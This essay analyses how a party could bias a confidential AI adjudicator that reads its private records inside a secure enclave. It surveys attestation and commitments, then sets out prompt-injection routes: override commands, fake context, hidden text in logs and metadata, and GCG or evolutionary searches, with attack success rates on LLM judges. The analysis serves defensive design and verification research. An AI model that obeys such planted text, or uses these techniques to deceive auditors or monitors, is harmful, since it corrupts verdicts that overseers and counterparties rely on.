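# How one party's private inputs could bias a confidential AI adjudicator, and what would prevent it

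## What is a confidential AI adjudicator, and how could a party influence it through its own inputs?

A confidential adjudicator is an AI system that reads private records in a sealed environment and releases only an agreed verdict. It is meant to settle a question of fact between two parties who do not trust each other, without either opening its files to the other. The submitting party is the side whose records the system reads, and the other side is the rival that relies on the verdict. The submission is everything the submitting party gives the adjudicator, including explanations and formatting as well as records. The submitting party therefore prepares the evidence in its own case, and the other side cannot see that evidence.

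Suppose two AI developers, A and B, work in rival countries and have agreed to cap the size of training jobs (a training job is one long computation that produces or improves an AI model). Since then, A has run 1,000 jobs, 12 of which broke the cap. A refuses to show B its records because they would reveal what A is building and how. So a sealed AI system reads A's records and sends B one of two answers, COMPLIANT or NOT COMPLIANT. The correct answer is NOT COMPLIANT, but A wants B to receive COMPLIANT.

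### Why rivals want a trusted third party

In 1982, long before language models, the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed the millionaires' problem, in which two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. A human go-between could compare the figures and announce the answer, but would then know both. Yao showed that the millionaires can get the answer without a go-between. His work led to secure multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography in which several parties with private inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ jointly compute an agreed function $y = F(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ and learn nothing except the result.

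The usual method for two parties breaks the calculation down into elementary logic gates, which together form a circuit. One party encrypts the table of possible results for every gate, along with its own input, and sends the encrypted circuit to the other. The second party obtains the keys that match its own input through a procedure that keeps this input hidden, then works through the gates to an encrypted answer. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, give the example of two companies that want to know how many age groups they both target. Each company writes its age groups as a row of ones and zeros, and the circuit compares the rows and counts the matches. The work required grows in proportion to the size of the circuit and the inputs.

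This would work for A and B if A's records were a list of 1,000 numbers, since the circuit would only have to compare each number with the cap. Real records are more likely to be scheduler logs, configuration files, invoices and messages between engineers, and the hard questions are about what those records mean. One such question is whether five jobs that each stayed under the cap were really one job split into five. Another is whether "continued from checkpoint" in a log means that two entries belong together. Nobody knows how to write logic gates by hand that answer questions like these.

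In principle, A and B could run a language model itself under encryption and use it to interpret meaning, but computing time is the obstacle. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) gives the reported overhead of such methods as hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word). Even at 100 seconds per token, an adjudicator that wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict would need more than a day per question.

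### The proposal: a model in place of the go-between

Shumailov and colleagues proposed in January 2025 that a capable machine learning model could itself play the trusted third party. In their design, which they call a trusted capable model environment, the parties agree beforehand on

- a model;
- a prompt, which is the instruction the model receives;
- input constraints, which limit what each party may submit;
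- output constraints, which limit what the system may release.

For the millionaires, these could be Google's open model Gemma, a prompt asking which of two numbers is bigger, a rule that the inputs must be 32-bit integers, and a rule that the output must be either "first" or "second". For A and B, they would be a model that both accept, a prompt asking whether any training job exceeded the cap, a list of the kinds of file that A may submit, and a rule that the output must be one of the two verdicts.

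The design also requires that the model neither learn from the data it processes nor carry anything over to the next run, so that nothing private remains in it afterwards. Shumailov and colleagues describe an ideal physical version as a chip with an open model built into it. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with its blueprints, place it in a cage that blocks radio signals, and power it down after use to wipe its memory.

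One of their examples is close to the situation of A and B. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores its customers' data carelessly, and the business wants to protect its trade secrets. The two agree on a model and a prompt. The model reads the code and how the system accesses its database, and can output only YES or NO.

An AI adjudicator can handle a wider range of questions than cryptography can, because the parties can use ordinary language, but it offers less certainty. A cryptographic protocol comes with a proof that rests on a hard mathematical problem, whereas the adjudicator's privacy and correctness depend on how well the model and the system around it behave in practice. Shumailov and colleagues concede that part of this weakness is inherent, because nobody can map a question in human language exactly onto a mathematical function. In a small test, they asked Gemini 1.5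 Flash, a lightweight model from 2024, to check whether proposed colourings of 1,000 random networks obeyed the rule that no two linked points may share a colour, and it was right 35% of the time. That figure is a poor guide to current models. The model more often succeeded in writing correct code for the check, a more durable finding that suggests giving the calculation to a program and leaving the model to interpret the text.

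### Trusted execution environments, attestation and commitments

A sealed adjudicator has to run on somebody's computer, and the computer's owner could normally read everything on it. A trusted execution environment, also called an enclave, is hardware that runs code in isolation so that even the owner cannot read or alter the computation.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how current enclaves work. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip generates a separate, temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. A cloud operator who physically removed the memory would find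 only encrypted data.

Large models run on graphics processors, which were less secure when Shumailov and colleagues wrote. They pointed out that Nvidia's H100 and H200 did not keep data in their own memory confidential the way ordinary processors do, and did not guarantee statelessness, so an operator had to isolate the machine and switch it off and on between uses.

Isolation alone would leave B in the dark, because B could not tell which program was running inside. Attestation fills this gap. It is a signed proof from the hardware of which code ran and, in some designs, which model and inputs the code used. The proof relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from any file. If a single character of the file changes, the fingerprint changes completely. As the enclave loads its software it computes a hash of each layer, and the hardware signs the result. Duddu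 and He write this as

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(\mathrm{Hash}(\mathrm{code}), \mathrm{nonce})$$

where $sk$ is the secret key in the hardware and the nonce is a random number that the person checking has just chosen. The nonce prevents a dishonest operator from presenting an old proof as a new one.

B checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. The comparison is useful only if B knows which software the expected fingerprint belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore build the software from public source code so that everyone who builds it gets a bit-for-bit identical file. B can rebuild it and compute the fingerprint itself, or rely on someone who has. A makes the same checks before uploading any records.

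Both sides must still trust the manufacturer for the lowest layers of software on the chip, which are closed-source. According to Trask and colleagues, the guarantees fail if the manufacturer and the cloud provider collude, or if the secrets in the chip leak. The guarantees may be good enough for a commercial dispute, but A and B are in rival countries. Harack (2026) warns in *AI Verification* that industry did not design confidential computing (computing inside such hardware) to withstand a determined attack by a great power. For the most sensitive secrets, he suggests adding a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

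The last of the three tools is the commitment, a published fingerprint of data that fixes its content without revealing it. Suppose A publishes a hash of each job record on the day the job ends. When A later uploads the records, the enclave can hash them and compare the results with the published hashes. If A has edited a record since publishing its hash, the two won't match, but a record that was false from the start will still match. A short record with few possible contents needs a random number mixed in before it is hashed, because otherwise B could hash every possible record and see which one fits.

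### Two systems that run

Duddu and He built a working version of the idea, which they call a trusted model environment. It runs on an Intel server processor and an Nvidia H100, both in their confidential modes. They tested it with three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one application, a party submits a private document and other parties ask free-text questions about it. A and B's situation is much the same, since A's records are the document and the question is whether A complied with the cap.

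Most of the engineering is meant to keep the answer from revealing the document's contents. Duddu and He retrain the main model to resist attempts to make it repeat sensitive passages. A second model, the monitor, inspects every answer for indirect leaks, and if it finds one, a paraphraser rewrites the answer without the protected detail. The main model also pads its answers to a fixed length, because an observer could otherwise learn something from how long an answer takes.

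The enclave signs a fingerprint of the model's weights and a fingerprint of each private input. After the model answers, the enclave signs another fingerprint that ties the prompt, inputs, model and output together. In the example, B could use these signatures to confirm that the verdict it received came from the agreed model, run with the agreed prompt on the committed records. Requesting a new hardware attestation for every step would be slow, so the enclave creates its own signing key, gets one hardware attestation for it, and uses that key from then on.

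These protections favour the owner of the document. Duddu and He's threat model includes a party that tries to corrupt the result, but their attack success rate is the share of released answers that disclose sensitive inputs. Their test attacks come from the people asking the questions, whereas in the case of A and B, it is the owner of the document who has a reason to attack.

An open-source prototype from 2026, the auditor in a box, focuses on the agreement between the parties. It too runs an open-weight model inside a trusted execution environment. Before anything runs, the two sides negotiate and sign a plan that sets out the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs. Each step is either program code, which the parties sign word for word, or a call to a named open model with a fixed prompt. Each party then encrypts its data with the enclave's key and sends it in. Changing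 the plan requires both signatures, and changing the enclave's code makes the attestation fail. The design also lets a party appeal a verdict it considers wrong.

In one sample plan, an AI developer wants to scan a customer's encrypted conversations for misuse. The first step checks that the developer's search instructions fall within a published monitoring policy. If they do, the next step applies them to the conversations; otherwise, nothing else runs. A fixed program then looks for personal data in the results, and a final check against the policy determines whether the developer sees the results.

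The last step of a plan can be a deterministic filter, meaning ordinary code that always treats the same input in the same way. If the filter discards everything except a single yes or no, at most one bit of information leaves the box in each run, however badly the model behaves. If A and B ran a check every week for a year, the verdicts could tell B at most 52 bits about A's records. This gives A very strong assurance, but it doesn't address B's worry that the one bit might be wrong.

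### Who wants such systems, and how far pilots have gone

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research group Forethought, gives the clearest description of the role. In its hypothetical example, an organisation wants to make a credible statement about its work without disclosing confidential material. The organisation and its counterpart jointly hire an AI auditor and specify the questions. The auditor reviews all of the organisation's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then sends both sides a report on its conclusions, how good its access to the data was, and whether it encountered attempts to distort its findings. Afterwards, the operator deletes the data. In a companion sketch, neutral AI adjudicators settle contract disputes cheaply and add a small penalty when they detect probable fraud or manipulation.

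Forethought sees confidential monitoring as particularly valuable for international agreements, where monitoring is often the bottleneck, and Harack makes a similar case for a treaty on AI between the United States and China. Forethought also rates it as one of the harder technologies on its list, since the useful versions may need to be very reliable. In its view, current systems cannot weigh conflicting digital evidence about real-world events. If so, this is a serious gap for an adjudicator whose evidence comes from an interested party.

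The sealed machine has been tested in practice, but AI judging inside it hardly has. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined ran a pilot with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the AI developer Anthropic to test one organisation's model on another's questions without either seeing the other's material. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the pilot in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Both sides reviewed and signed the code, which ran in an H100 enclave. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data and computing the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and nearly all the rest was spent agreeing on what to run.

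However, the pilot used no secret material. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset for the institute's confidential tests. Harack argues that the approach could be used at scale today, which seems optimistic given these stand-ins. Trask and colleagues acknowledged in a later report that the pilot did not protect two organisations' real proprietary assets.

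In a 2026 trial, Google DeepMind's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered unpublished test prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute inside an H100 enclave on Google's cloud. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. In both this trial and the earlier one, the model inside the enclave was being tested. Neither trial used an AI system to read one rival's account of its own conduct and rule on it for the other.

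### What A can do with its submission

In 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the proposal of Shumailov and colleagues, though he called it "still mostly science fiction". He gave the example of asking which of two business plans is the riskier investment. But discussions of trusted third parties often assume honest inputs. Schneier's *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* opens with a version of the millionaires' problem in which two people compare incomes, and it stipulates that both want the true answer, so neither has a reason to lie, whereas A does.

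The closest published parallel is Bicakci (2026), *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, which proposes running an AI evaluator of grant applications inside a trusted execution environment, with human reviewers making the final decision. Like A, an applicant writes the documents being evaluated and benefits from a favourable reading, so Bicakci's list of threats includes proposals that play to the model's known biases and instructions hidden in white text or file metadata. Bicakci also cautions that attestation does not certify that a decision is good.

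Four routes are open to A:

- Through prompt injection, A places text in a log or a job description that the language model treats as an instruction, for example an instruction about which verdict to give.
- Through selective submission, A hands over the 988 true records of jobs that respected the cap and leaves out the 12 that broke it.
- Through framing, A submits all 1,000 records but words, orders or explains the facts so that the 12 oversized jobs look like something the cap does not cover.
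- Through forgery, A alters the figures in the 12 records or invents records of jobs that never ran.

Selective submission and framing need no false record at all, so a check that every record is genuine would let both of them through.

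## Why do the guarantees of confidential computing not stop this?

A can use any of the four routes without breaking into the enclave, faking a signature or tampering with the model. A can follow the protocol and upload a misleading submission, and the enclave will process it correctly. B then receives a valid proof that the agreed model ran on A's files and output COMPLIANT, but the proof does not show what happened in A's data centres, which is what B wanted to know.

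### Cryptography has the same gap

Secure multi-party computation does not solve this problem either. Cryptographers judge a protocol against an imaginary world in which each party gives its input to a perfectly honest go-between, who computes $F$ and returns the result. A real protocol counts as secure if a dishonest party can achieve only what it could also have achieved in the imaginary world.

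In that imaginary world, though, a dishonest party may submit any input. If A holds $x_A$ but submits $x_A'$, which cryptographers call input substitution, the go-between returns $F(x_A', x_B)$, and a secure protocol may do the same. A millionaire with 3 million who enters 9 million can win the comparison, and the protocol still counts as secure. A secure protocol must still stop him from choosing his number after seeing his rival's, and from replacing the comparison with another calculation.

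Substitution does little harm when a false input mainly hurts the party that enters it. If two companies compare customer lists because both want to know the true overlap, a company that enters a false list gets a useless answer. A has the opposite incentive, because a false input gets it the answer it wants.

Shumailov and colleagues give their model environment the same two goals as multi-party computation, privacy and correctness. Correctness means that the output is $F$ of the parties' private data, but the environment can compute $F$ only on the data it receives. If A uploads only the 988 records that respected the cap, COMPLIANT is the correct output for those records.

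### What each signature proves

The signed evidence in Duddu and He's system is a chain, and B can check each link. The first link, the model measurement $\sigma_M$, identifies the model that ran, including every parameter. It doesn't show how that model behaves when it reads records like A's, so B has to test that beforehand.

The second link is the input commitment $\sigma_{in}$, a signed hash of A's submission. The enclave computes this hash from the copy in its own protected memory, so nobody can swap the file between the hashing and the reading. But B cannot recompute the hash without seeing the file. Duddu and He assume that the owner of a private input publishes a commitment to it, against which others can check the signed hash. A therefore supplies both the file and the commitment used to check it. A match proves that the model read the file A had committed to, but that file could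 be an incomplete set of records or a log with a planted instruction.

An early commitment protects B better than a late one, because A cannot then rewrite a record after learning what the adjudicator will ask. But A could still have recorded false figures from the start, or published no hash for a job it meant to hide. To guard against this, B needs evidence that originates outside A's control, such as records signed at their source.

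The last link, the proof of inference, ties the agreed prompt $\pi$ and the first two links to the output:

$$\sigma_{inf} = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(\mathrm{Hash}(\pi, \sigma_{in}, \sigma_M, \mathrm{output}), \mathrm{nonce})$$

This signature is equally valid if a sentence hidden in a log caused the output.

For searches of a private database, Duddu and He add an attestation that looks closer to what B needs. The enclave reads every record in a fixed order, then signs the number of records it read together with a fingerprint of the whole database. This is mainly meant to hide which records mattered to the answer, but the signature also shows that the enclave skipped none. B could therefore confirm that the adjudicator read all 988 records in the database, but could not tell that A had run 1,000 jobs.

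Rinberg's *Auditor in a box* (2026), which describes the open-source prototype with the jointly signed plan, distinguishes positive from negative commitments. A signed check can give a positive commitment, meaning an answer about the data that went through it. By default it doesn't give a negative commitment, meaning an assurance that the company isn't doing the forbidden thing somewhere else. If A has a second data centre whose logs never enter the box, every signature from the box will still be valid.

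### What the security tests measured

In Duddu and He's experiments, attackers ask questions designed to extract secrets from somebody else's document, so the results do not cover A's case. Without any defence, these questions succeeded every time against two of the three models and more than half the time against the third. With the retrained model and the output monitor in place, at most 3% of the answers about documents disclosed a secret. Duddu and He also tried an adaptive attack, with questions optimised to get past both the model and the monitor, and again counted disclosures.

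Answer quality was measured separately, on reading-comprehension questions about ordinary passages that nobody had written to mislead the model. The score was the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The best of the three models scored 0.813 without the defences and 0.804 with them, so the defences reduced accuracy only slightly on honest documents. The tests did not measure how often a document's owner could change the answer. The attack success rate would not reveal this either, because a false COMPLIANT discloses no secret and would therefore count as a success for the defence.

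The retraining may not protect the verdict from manipulated evidence. It trains the model to keep secrets out of its answers even when an attacker disturbs its internal state in the worst possible way, which is a different skill from judging a dishonest document correctly. Even against leaks, the benefits carried over unevenly. When questions asked for secrets indirectly, retraining alone raised one model's rate of word-for-word leaks from 22% to 33%, although the results varied widely between runs. Adding the monitor brought the rate down to 5%.

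### A language model reads the rules and the evidence together

A can lie to the adjudicator, as it could to a circuit, but A's inputs could also change how the adjudicator decides. A circuit that compares job sizes with a cap will do so whatever numbers A enters. A can lie about the numbers, but no number will make the circuit skip the comparison and approve everything.

A language model receives the agreed question and A's submission as one stream of text, and both affect what it does next. In the sample prompt that Shumailov and colleagues give for the millionaires' problem, the rule for comparing the fortunes comes first, and the two figures fill blanks in the same passage. This prompt is safe from planted instructions because the agreed limit to 32-bit integers makes the inputs too short to hold a sentence. Shumailov and colleagues assume that the environment will clean inputs properly,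 and suggest formal grammars to define what it may accept. This works well for integers but is much harder for messages between engineers, because a format that allows ordinary prose also allows an instruction written in ordinary prose.

The difference can be put more exactly. Let $F(x)$ be the verdict that the agreed rule requires for submission $x$, and let $M(\pi, x)$ be the verdict the model gives under prompt $\pi$. Tests can show that the two agree on nearly all of a sample of ordinary submissions. But A needs only one $x$ for which

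$$F(x) = \text{NOT COMPLIANT} \quad \text{and} \quad M(\pi, x) = \text{COMPLIANT}$$

and A chooses $x$. A model that erred on one ordinary submission in 10,000 would look excellent in a test, yet it would be worthless to B if A could find a submission of that kind and upload it. With input substitution, B gets the right answer to a false input. Here B can get a wrong answer even though A has handed over all 1,000 true records, because one of them also contains a planted sentence.

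Giving part of the work to ordinary code reduces the risk. The model could extract the size of each job from the logs, and a fixed program could compare the sizes with the cap. A planted sentence could then no longer determine the verdict directly, but it might still cause the model to extract the wrong size.

### The case against a private AI auditor

A commenter on an online forum combined these weaknesses into one argument in response to Hendrycks's *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), a post about how rival states might keep each other from building superintelligent AI. The post suggests that AIs could inspect a rival's code and send out single-bit signals of compliance, which might make states more willing to accept inspection.

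The commenter replied that such an auditor would need a real solution to adversarial robustness, the ability of a model to keep working on inputs built to fool it, because of who the adversary is:

- it is a state;
- it knows how the auditor was trained and probably has its weights, since it would hardly have agreed to the inspection otherwise;
- it knows and controls the data that the auditor will inspect;
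- it never has to show that data to the other side if it passes.

The commenter also argued that if securing computers against a superpower is as daunting as the post describes, an AI auditor built in the same period is unlikely to be secure either.

A is a state, which matters for more than its budget. *Auditor in a box* assumes that neither party wants to be caught cheating, and gives a lawsuit as an example of how to respond to a confirmed prompt injection. B has no court that could reliably impose such a penalty on a rival country. Even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, however, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could probably verify many agreements on AI. According to the report, rules for AI development in data centres could become verifiable within a few years, given serious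 effort. One scheme it describes involves installing purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres, so it does not rely solely on an AI's reading of uploaded files.

The claim about weights is plausible but less certain, and the commenter qualified it with "probably". Attestation is more useful with open models, because a fingerprint means little to someone who has never seen the weights, and open weights allow offline rehearsal. A reader of *Auditor in a box* proposed a closed alternative in which five models come from five auditing companies in five countries, and a gate releases only the majority's verdict. Because of the gate, A would not need to see the weights to be sure that little information gets out, but A would have to trust that the models were not rigged against it. The same reader noted that an untrusted model could signal a secret to B by raising a false alarm whenever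 it saw a particular training technique.

Control over the data is the premise that A and B can do most to change. The same reader thought uploaded data was too easy to tamper with, and wanted the box to connect to the data centre and make its own queries. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft written with rival states in mind. In his design, devices that tap the network capture the evidence, and a separate system evaluates random samples from records committed earlier. If the 12 oversized jobs were among 1,000 committed records, a random sample of 250 would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. But sampling can't find jobs that A kept out of the committed records, so the devices have to capture all the evidence.

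Better capture would mainly hinder forgery and selective submission. A's own staff still name the jobs, comment the configuration files and write the messages that cross the tapped cable, so a faithful recording preserves any planted instruction or misleading description. A can also win by framing or prompt injection without faking the logs of a huge training run, which may be too intricate for even a state to fake consistently.

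The last premise, that A need never show the data if it passes, is the most harmful when combined with the others. In an ordinary dispute, the other side reads the exhibits and can object to them. *Auditor in a box* includes an appeals process, but it relies on the party the auditor has flagged, which has both the evidence and the motive to correct a mistake. After a false COMPLIANT, A has no motive to appeal, and B would want to but lacks the evidence. Rinberg's answer is to make the auditor more sensitive, since appeals can correct the extra false alarms. That should help with borderline cases, but probably less with a planted instruction that dictates the verdict.

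The argument is therefore strong against the simplest design, in which an open model reads whatever A uploads and no one reviews the case afterward. It is weaker if the design captures records independently or lets B demand a review, because the third and fourth premises depend on what the parties agree to.

### The price of a one-bit answer

The one-bit filter that protects A's secrets also hides the reasons for the verdict. If the adjudicator had written that 12 jobs exceeded the cap but that it didn't count them because A's notes called them hardware tests, B might have objected that a hardware test doesn't run for six weeks. B sees only COMPLIANT, so it can't challenge that reasoning.

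Giving reasons can leak a lot of private information. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, a token can carry nearly 17 bits, so a 400-token explanation could in the worst case carry more than 6,600 bits of A's secrets. A filter for sensitive content would lower the risk but would not provide a comparable guarantee. The low leak rates that Duddu and He report apply to details that an automatic detector had already marked: people's names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. A is more worried about its training methods, which no such detector would recognise. When Duddu and He's paraphraser rewrites a flagged answer, it also removes indirect descriptions and anything else it classes as unnecessary, so it might remove the remark about hardware tests.

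The parties could agree on a short form that reveals more than the single bit but less than the full explanation. A count of the records read, up to 1,023, takes 10 bits, and a yes or no on whether the adjudicator noticed signs of manipulation takes one more, for a total of 12 bits with the verdict. If B knew from electricity use or chip purchases that A must have run about 1,000 jobs, a count of 600 would give B grounds to object, though a count of 988 probably would not.

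*Auditor in a box* proposes a public ledger that would list every rejected query and failed appeal, with a summary of a few words for each successful appeal. The ledger would show when a party kept resubmitting altered evidence, but it would not show the rehearsals of a party that had practised enough to pass at the first attempt.

A longer explanation of the verdict would help most against framing, because the misleading description is likely to appear in the explanation and B may know enough to challenge it. It would help less against a planted instruction, which can shape the explanation as well as the verdict. B would then receive a fluent but entirely false account of why A complied.

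## How could instructions hidden in the records change the verdict?

The adjudicator's own software delivers a planted instruction to the model. Suppose someone at A writes a sentence addressed to the adjudicator in the description field of a job record. The sentence then takes the same path as every honest line in the file:

1. The enclave decrypts A's files, and a program extracts the text from them.
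2. The program pastes this text into a template that also holds the agreed prompt, usually with markers to show where the records begin and end.
3. A tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, turns the whole template into one long row of numbers.
4. The model reads the row and predicts the next token, then the one after that, until it has written its reasoning and its verdict. Each prediction can draw on any earlier token, whether that token came from the agreed prompt or from A.

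The model cannot reliably separate instructions from data in such a row. For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks prompt injection may never be fully solved inside the model, according to the blog SuperAlign. OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The software can mark the boundary between prompt and records with reserved tokens and delete any copies of them from A's text so that A cannot forge the boundary. But the markers only show the model where A's text starts. The model's training determines whether it treats that text purely as evidence.

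Developers train language models on many examples in which the right response to a request is to carry it out. Further training teaches the model an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's and text inside a document has no authority. Following this hierarchy is a learned tendency, so it can fail on text unlike the training examples.

The adjudicator also cannot ignore everything A's staff wrote. If they wrote that a log lists job sizes in thousands, the model has to read the figures accordingly, but if they wrote that certain jobs should not count towards the cap, it has to disregard the note or at least check it against the agreement. Both notes are plain English sentences about how to read the records, so the model can only tell them apart by their meaning.

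### Where A could put the text

A's job records offer several places:

- Job names and file names. Engineers choose them freely, and a scheduler may repeat a job's name on every line of its log.
- Comments in configuration files and code. The training program skips them, so a planted comment leaves the job itself unchanged.
- Free-text fields and messages, such as the stated purpose of a job or a note to a colleague, where prose is normal.
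- Invisible text, such as characters with no width, white letters on a white page, or metadata (the information a file stores about itself). A person looking at the screen would miss it, but a program that extracts the text may pass it on.

In an ordinary attack, hiding the instruction matters because the owner of the inbox or browser might notice it. B never sees A's records, so A could leave its instruction visible. Invisible text would help A mainly if someone might inspect the records later, or if A wanted to keep its own engineers from noticing.

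Unusual characters can also disrupt the model directly by changing how the tokenizer splits words. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes an attack by Wei and colleagues that inserts emoji into harmful text without adding any instructions. The attack lowered the rate at which AI moderators flagged the text by 12% on average, and one moderator's rate fell from 71.9% to 3.5%.

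Early commitments would make a tailored attack harder, because A might have to plant its text before the parties had agreed on a model or prompt. They would protect less against phrases that work on many models and texts, some of which researchers have found.

### Commands, fake context and searched strings

The simplest injection is a direct command to give a particular verdict, often with a claim of authority or an order to ignore earlier instructions. Modern training targets such commands most directly, yet they have worked surprisingly well against AI judges. Maloyan and Namiot's *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) compared a direct override with a more elaborate technique that overloads the judge with complex words. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, the direct override worked better on all five models.

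Fake context imitates the layout of the template. Planted text might make a record appear to end, then add what looks like a new message from the operator or the conclusion of a finished review. If the model treats this text as genuine, it no longer treats it as part of A's evidence, so it does not apply the rule against obeying evidence. A variant imitates the judge's own reasoning and arrives at the result the attacker wants.

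In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the security firm Gray Swan, warns that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models treat as if they were genuine instructions. Such a passage would look out of place in an email, but it could go unnoticed in A's records, which are largely logs and configuration files.

With searched strings, a program does the writing. It looks for an insertion $s$ that makes the desired verdict as likely as possible:

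$$s^* = \arg\max_{s} \; P(\text{COMPLIANT} \mid \pi,\; x \text{ with } s \text{ inserted})$$

where $\pi$ is the agreed prompt and $x$ is A's submission. One widely used method, GCG, starts with an arbitrary string and swaps tokens one at a time, as *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) explains. It uses the model's internal scores to pick the swaps and keeps those that help. The result may be gibberish to a human reader.

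Other methods need only the judge's answers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) describes an evolutionary search that alters tokens and paraphrases sentences in a pool of candidate texts, then builds the next round from the most successful ones. Any such search needs many trials, which A could run on its own copy of the adjudicator if it had one.

### What attacks on AI judges have achieved

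Researchers have studied these attacks on language models that act as judges, usually by scoring answers written by other models. The person who submits an answer wants a higher score than it deserves, much as A wants a better verdict than its records deserve.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, ran the broadest test, with 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models. For tasks such as translation, summarisation, coding and mathematics, they had a weak model write a poor answer, checked by hand that it was poor, and then applied an attack to it. The judge either scored the attacked answer on its own, typically from 1 to 10, or chose between it and a correct reference answer.

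The strongest attack combined several hand-written templates. On translations, across four judge models, it succeeded in 94.55% of cases when the judge scored a single answer and in 51.06% when the judge chose between two, though "success" means something different in the two settings.

For single answers, Li and colleagues compute a gain for each case:

$$\text{gain} = 0.1\,(s' - s) - (q' - q)$$

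Here $s$ and $s'$ are the judge's scores before and after the attack, and $q$ and $q'$ are an automatic measure of the answer's real quality, from 0 to 1. Any gain above zero counts as a success. If the judge's score stays at 3 while the planted text lowers the measured quality from 0.50 to 0.45, the gain is 0.05 and the attack counts as a success. The 94.55% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an attack would turn NOT COMPLIANT into COMPLIANT.

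The same problem affects the result for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025. Attacks on it succeeded 82.82% of the time on average, but the average gain was only 0.12, or about 1.2 points out of 10. A shift of that size would change a yes-or-no verdict only in a close case. Attacks moved the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B much further, with an order to ignore its earlier instructions producing an average gain of 0.86, or about 8.6 points out of 10.

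In the two-answer test, an attack succeeds only if the judge fails to pick the correct answer, which is closer to a false verdict. The judges failed 51.06% of the time, so they were no better than random guessing at telling a good translation from a bad one. Some of those failures might have happened without an attack, because the measure does not subtract the judges' ordinary mistakes.

A has to flip the decision, which the two-answer test shows is harder than raising a score. But A also has an advantage, because the adjudicator reads A's records with no honest version from B to compare them with. Al Masoud and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by Raina and colleagues, judges that scored one text at a time were much easier to fool than judges that compared texts.

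The failure rate also varied with the kind of question. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the rate in the two-answer test was 74.0% for summaries of code and 69.6% for summaries of text, but only about 30% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that manipulation is harder when standards of correctness are clear. If that holds for A and B, an injection would be less likely to change the answer to "is this number above the cap?" than to "were these five jobs really one?"

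The wording of the judge's prompt made a large difference to how often attacks succeeded. When Li and colleagues attacked the small open model Mistral-7B with fake context, it failed 37.50% of the time under one common prompt, 96.25% under another and 14.17% under a prompt they had optimised for robustness. A and B negotiate their prompt, so A could propose wording that sounds fair but makes the model easier to attack, and B might not notice. The survey describes a study by Ding and colleagues in which subtle edits to a judge's scoring rules cut its accuracy on the targeted questions by up to 27.9%. The judge still did well on standard tests, and independent evaluators rated the edited rules higher than the originals.

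None of the eight defences solved the problem. The one that blocked the most attacks still let 16.79% through and preserved less than a third of the judge's normal performance. Li and colleagues did not test attackers who knew which defence they faced.

Li and colleagues then tested PAI-Judge, a commercial judge from Alibaba. Ready-made attacks barely changed its scores. Using another model to rewrite a flawed answer repeatedly in response to the scores did not reliably help either. Finally, they added long stretches of irrelevant text, and the overall score for the same flawed answer varied between about 4 and 8 depending on the length of the padding. This was a single example, but it is still a concern for an adjudicator that must read a thousand job records, because A could easily add irrelevant material.

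### How well searched strings work, and on which models

Maloyan and Namiot tried four attacks on five models and four tasks. Their evolutionary search had the highest success rate, 73.8%, on Gemma-3-4B, an open model with only 4 billion parameters. Attacks on the larger Gemma-3-27B still succeeded up to 67.7% of the time. The two proprietary models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, had lower rates, but they date from 2023 and 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

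The attacks that altered the judge's own instructions succeeded more often than those placed inside the submitted text, by 15 percentage points on average. A cannot change a prompt that both sides have signed, so its success rate might be below the headline figures. But Maloyan reports that attacks built for one open model worked on another up to 62.6% of the time, so A might be able to prepare an attack without knowing which open model the adjudicator would use.

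The evidence on this kind of transfer is mixed. Al Masoud and colleagues report that Raina and colleagues, searching on a small model, found phrases of as few as four words that made larger models give top marks to any text. But Li and colleagues found that strings searched with access to a model's internals transferred poorly under their computing limits, and that hand-written templates did better. Attacks are much more successful when the string is optimised against the model that will judge it. JudgeDeceiver, an attack of this kind by Shi and colleagues, succeeded between 89% and 99% of the time. Because A learns from attestation exactly which model it will face, such direct attacks are the more relevant case if the model's weights are public.

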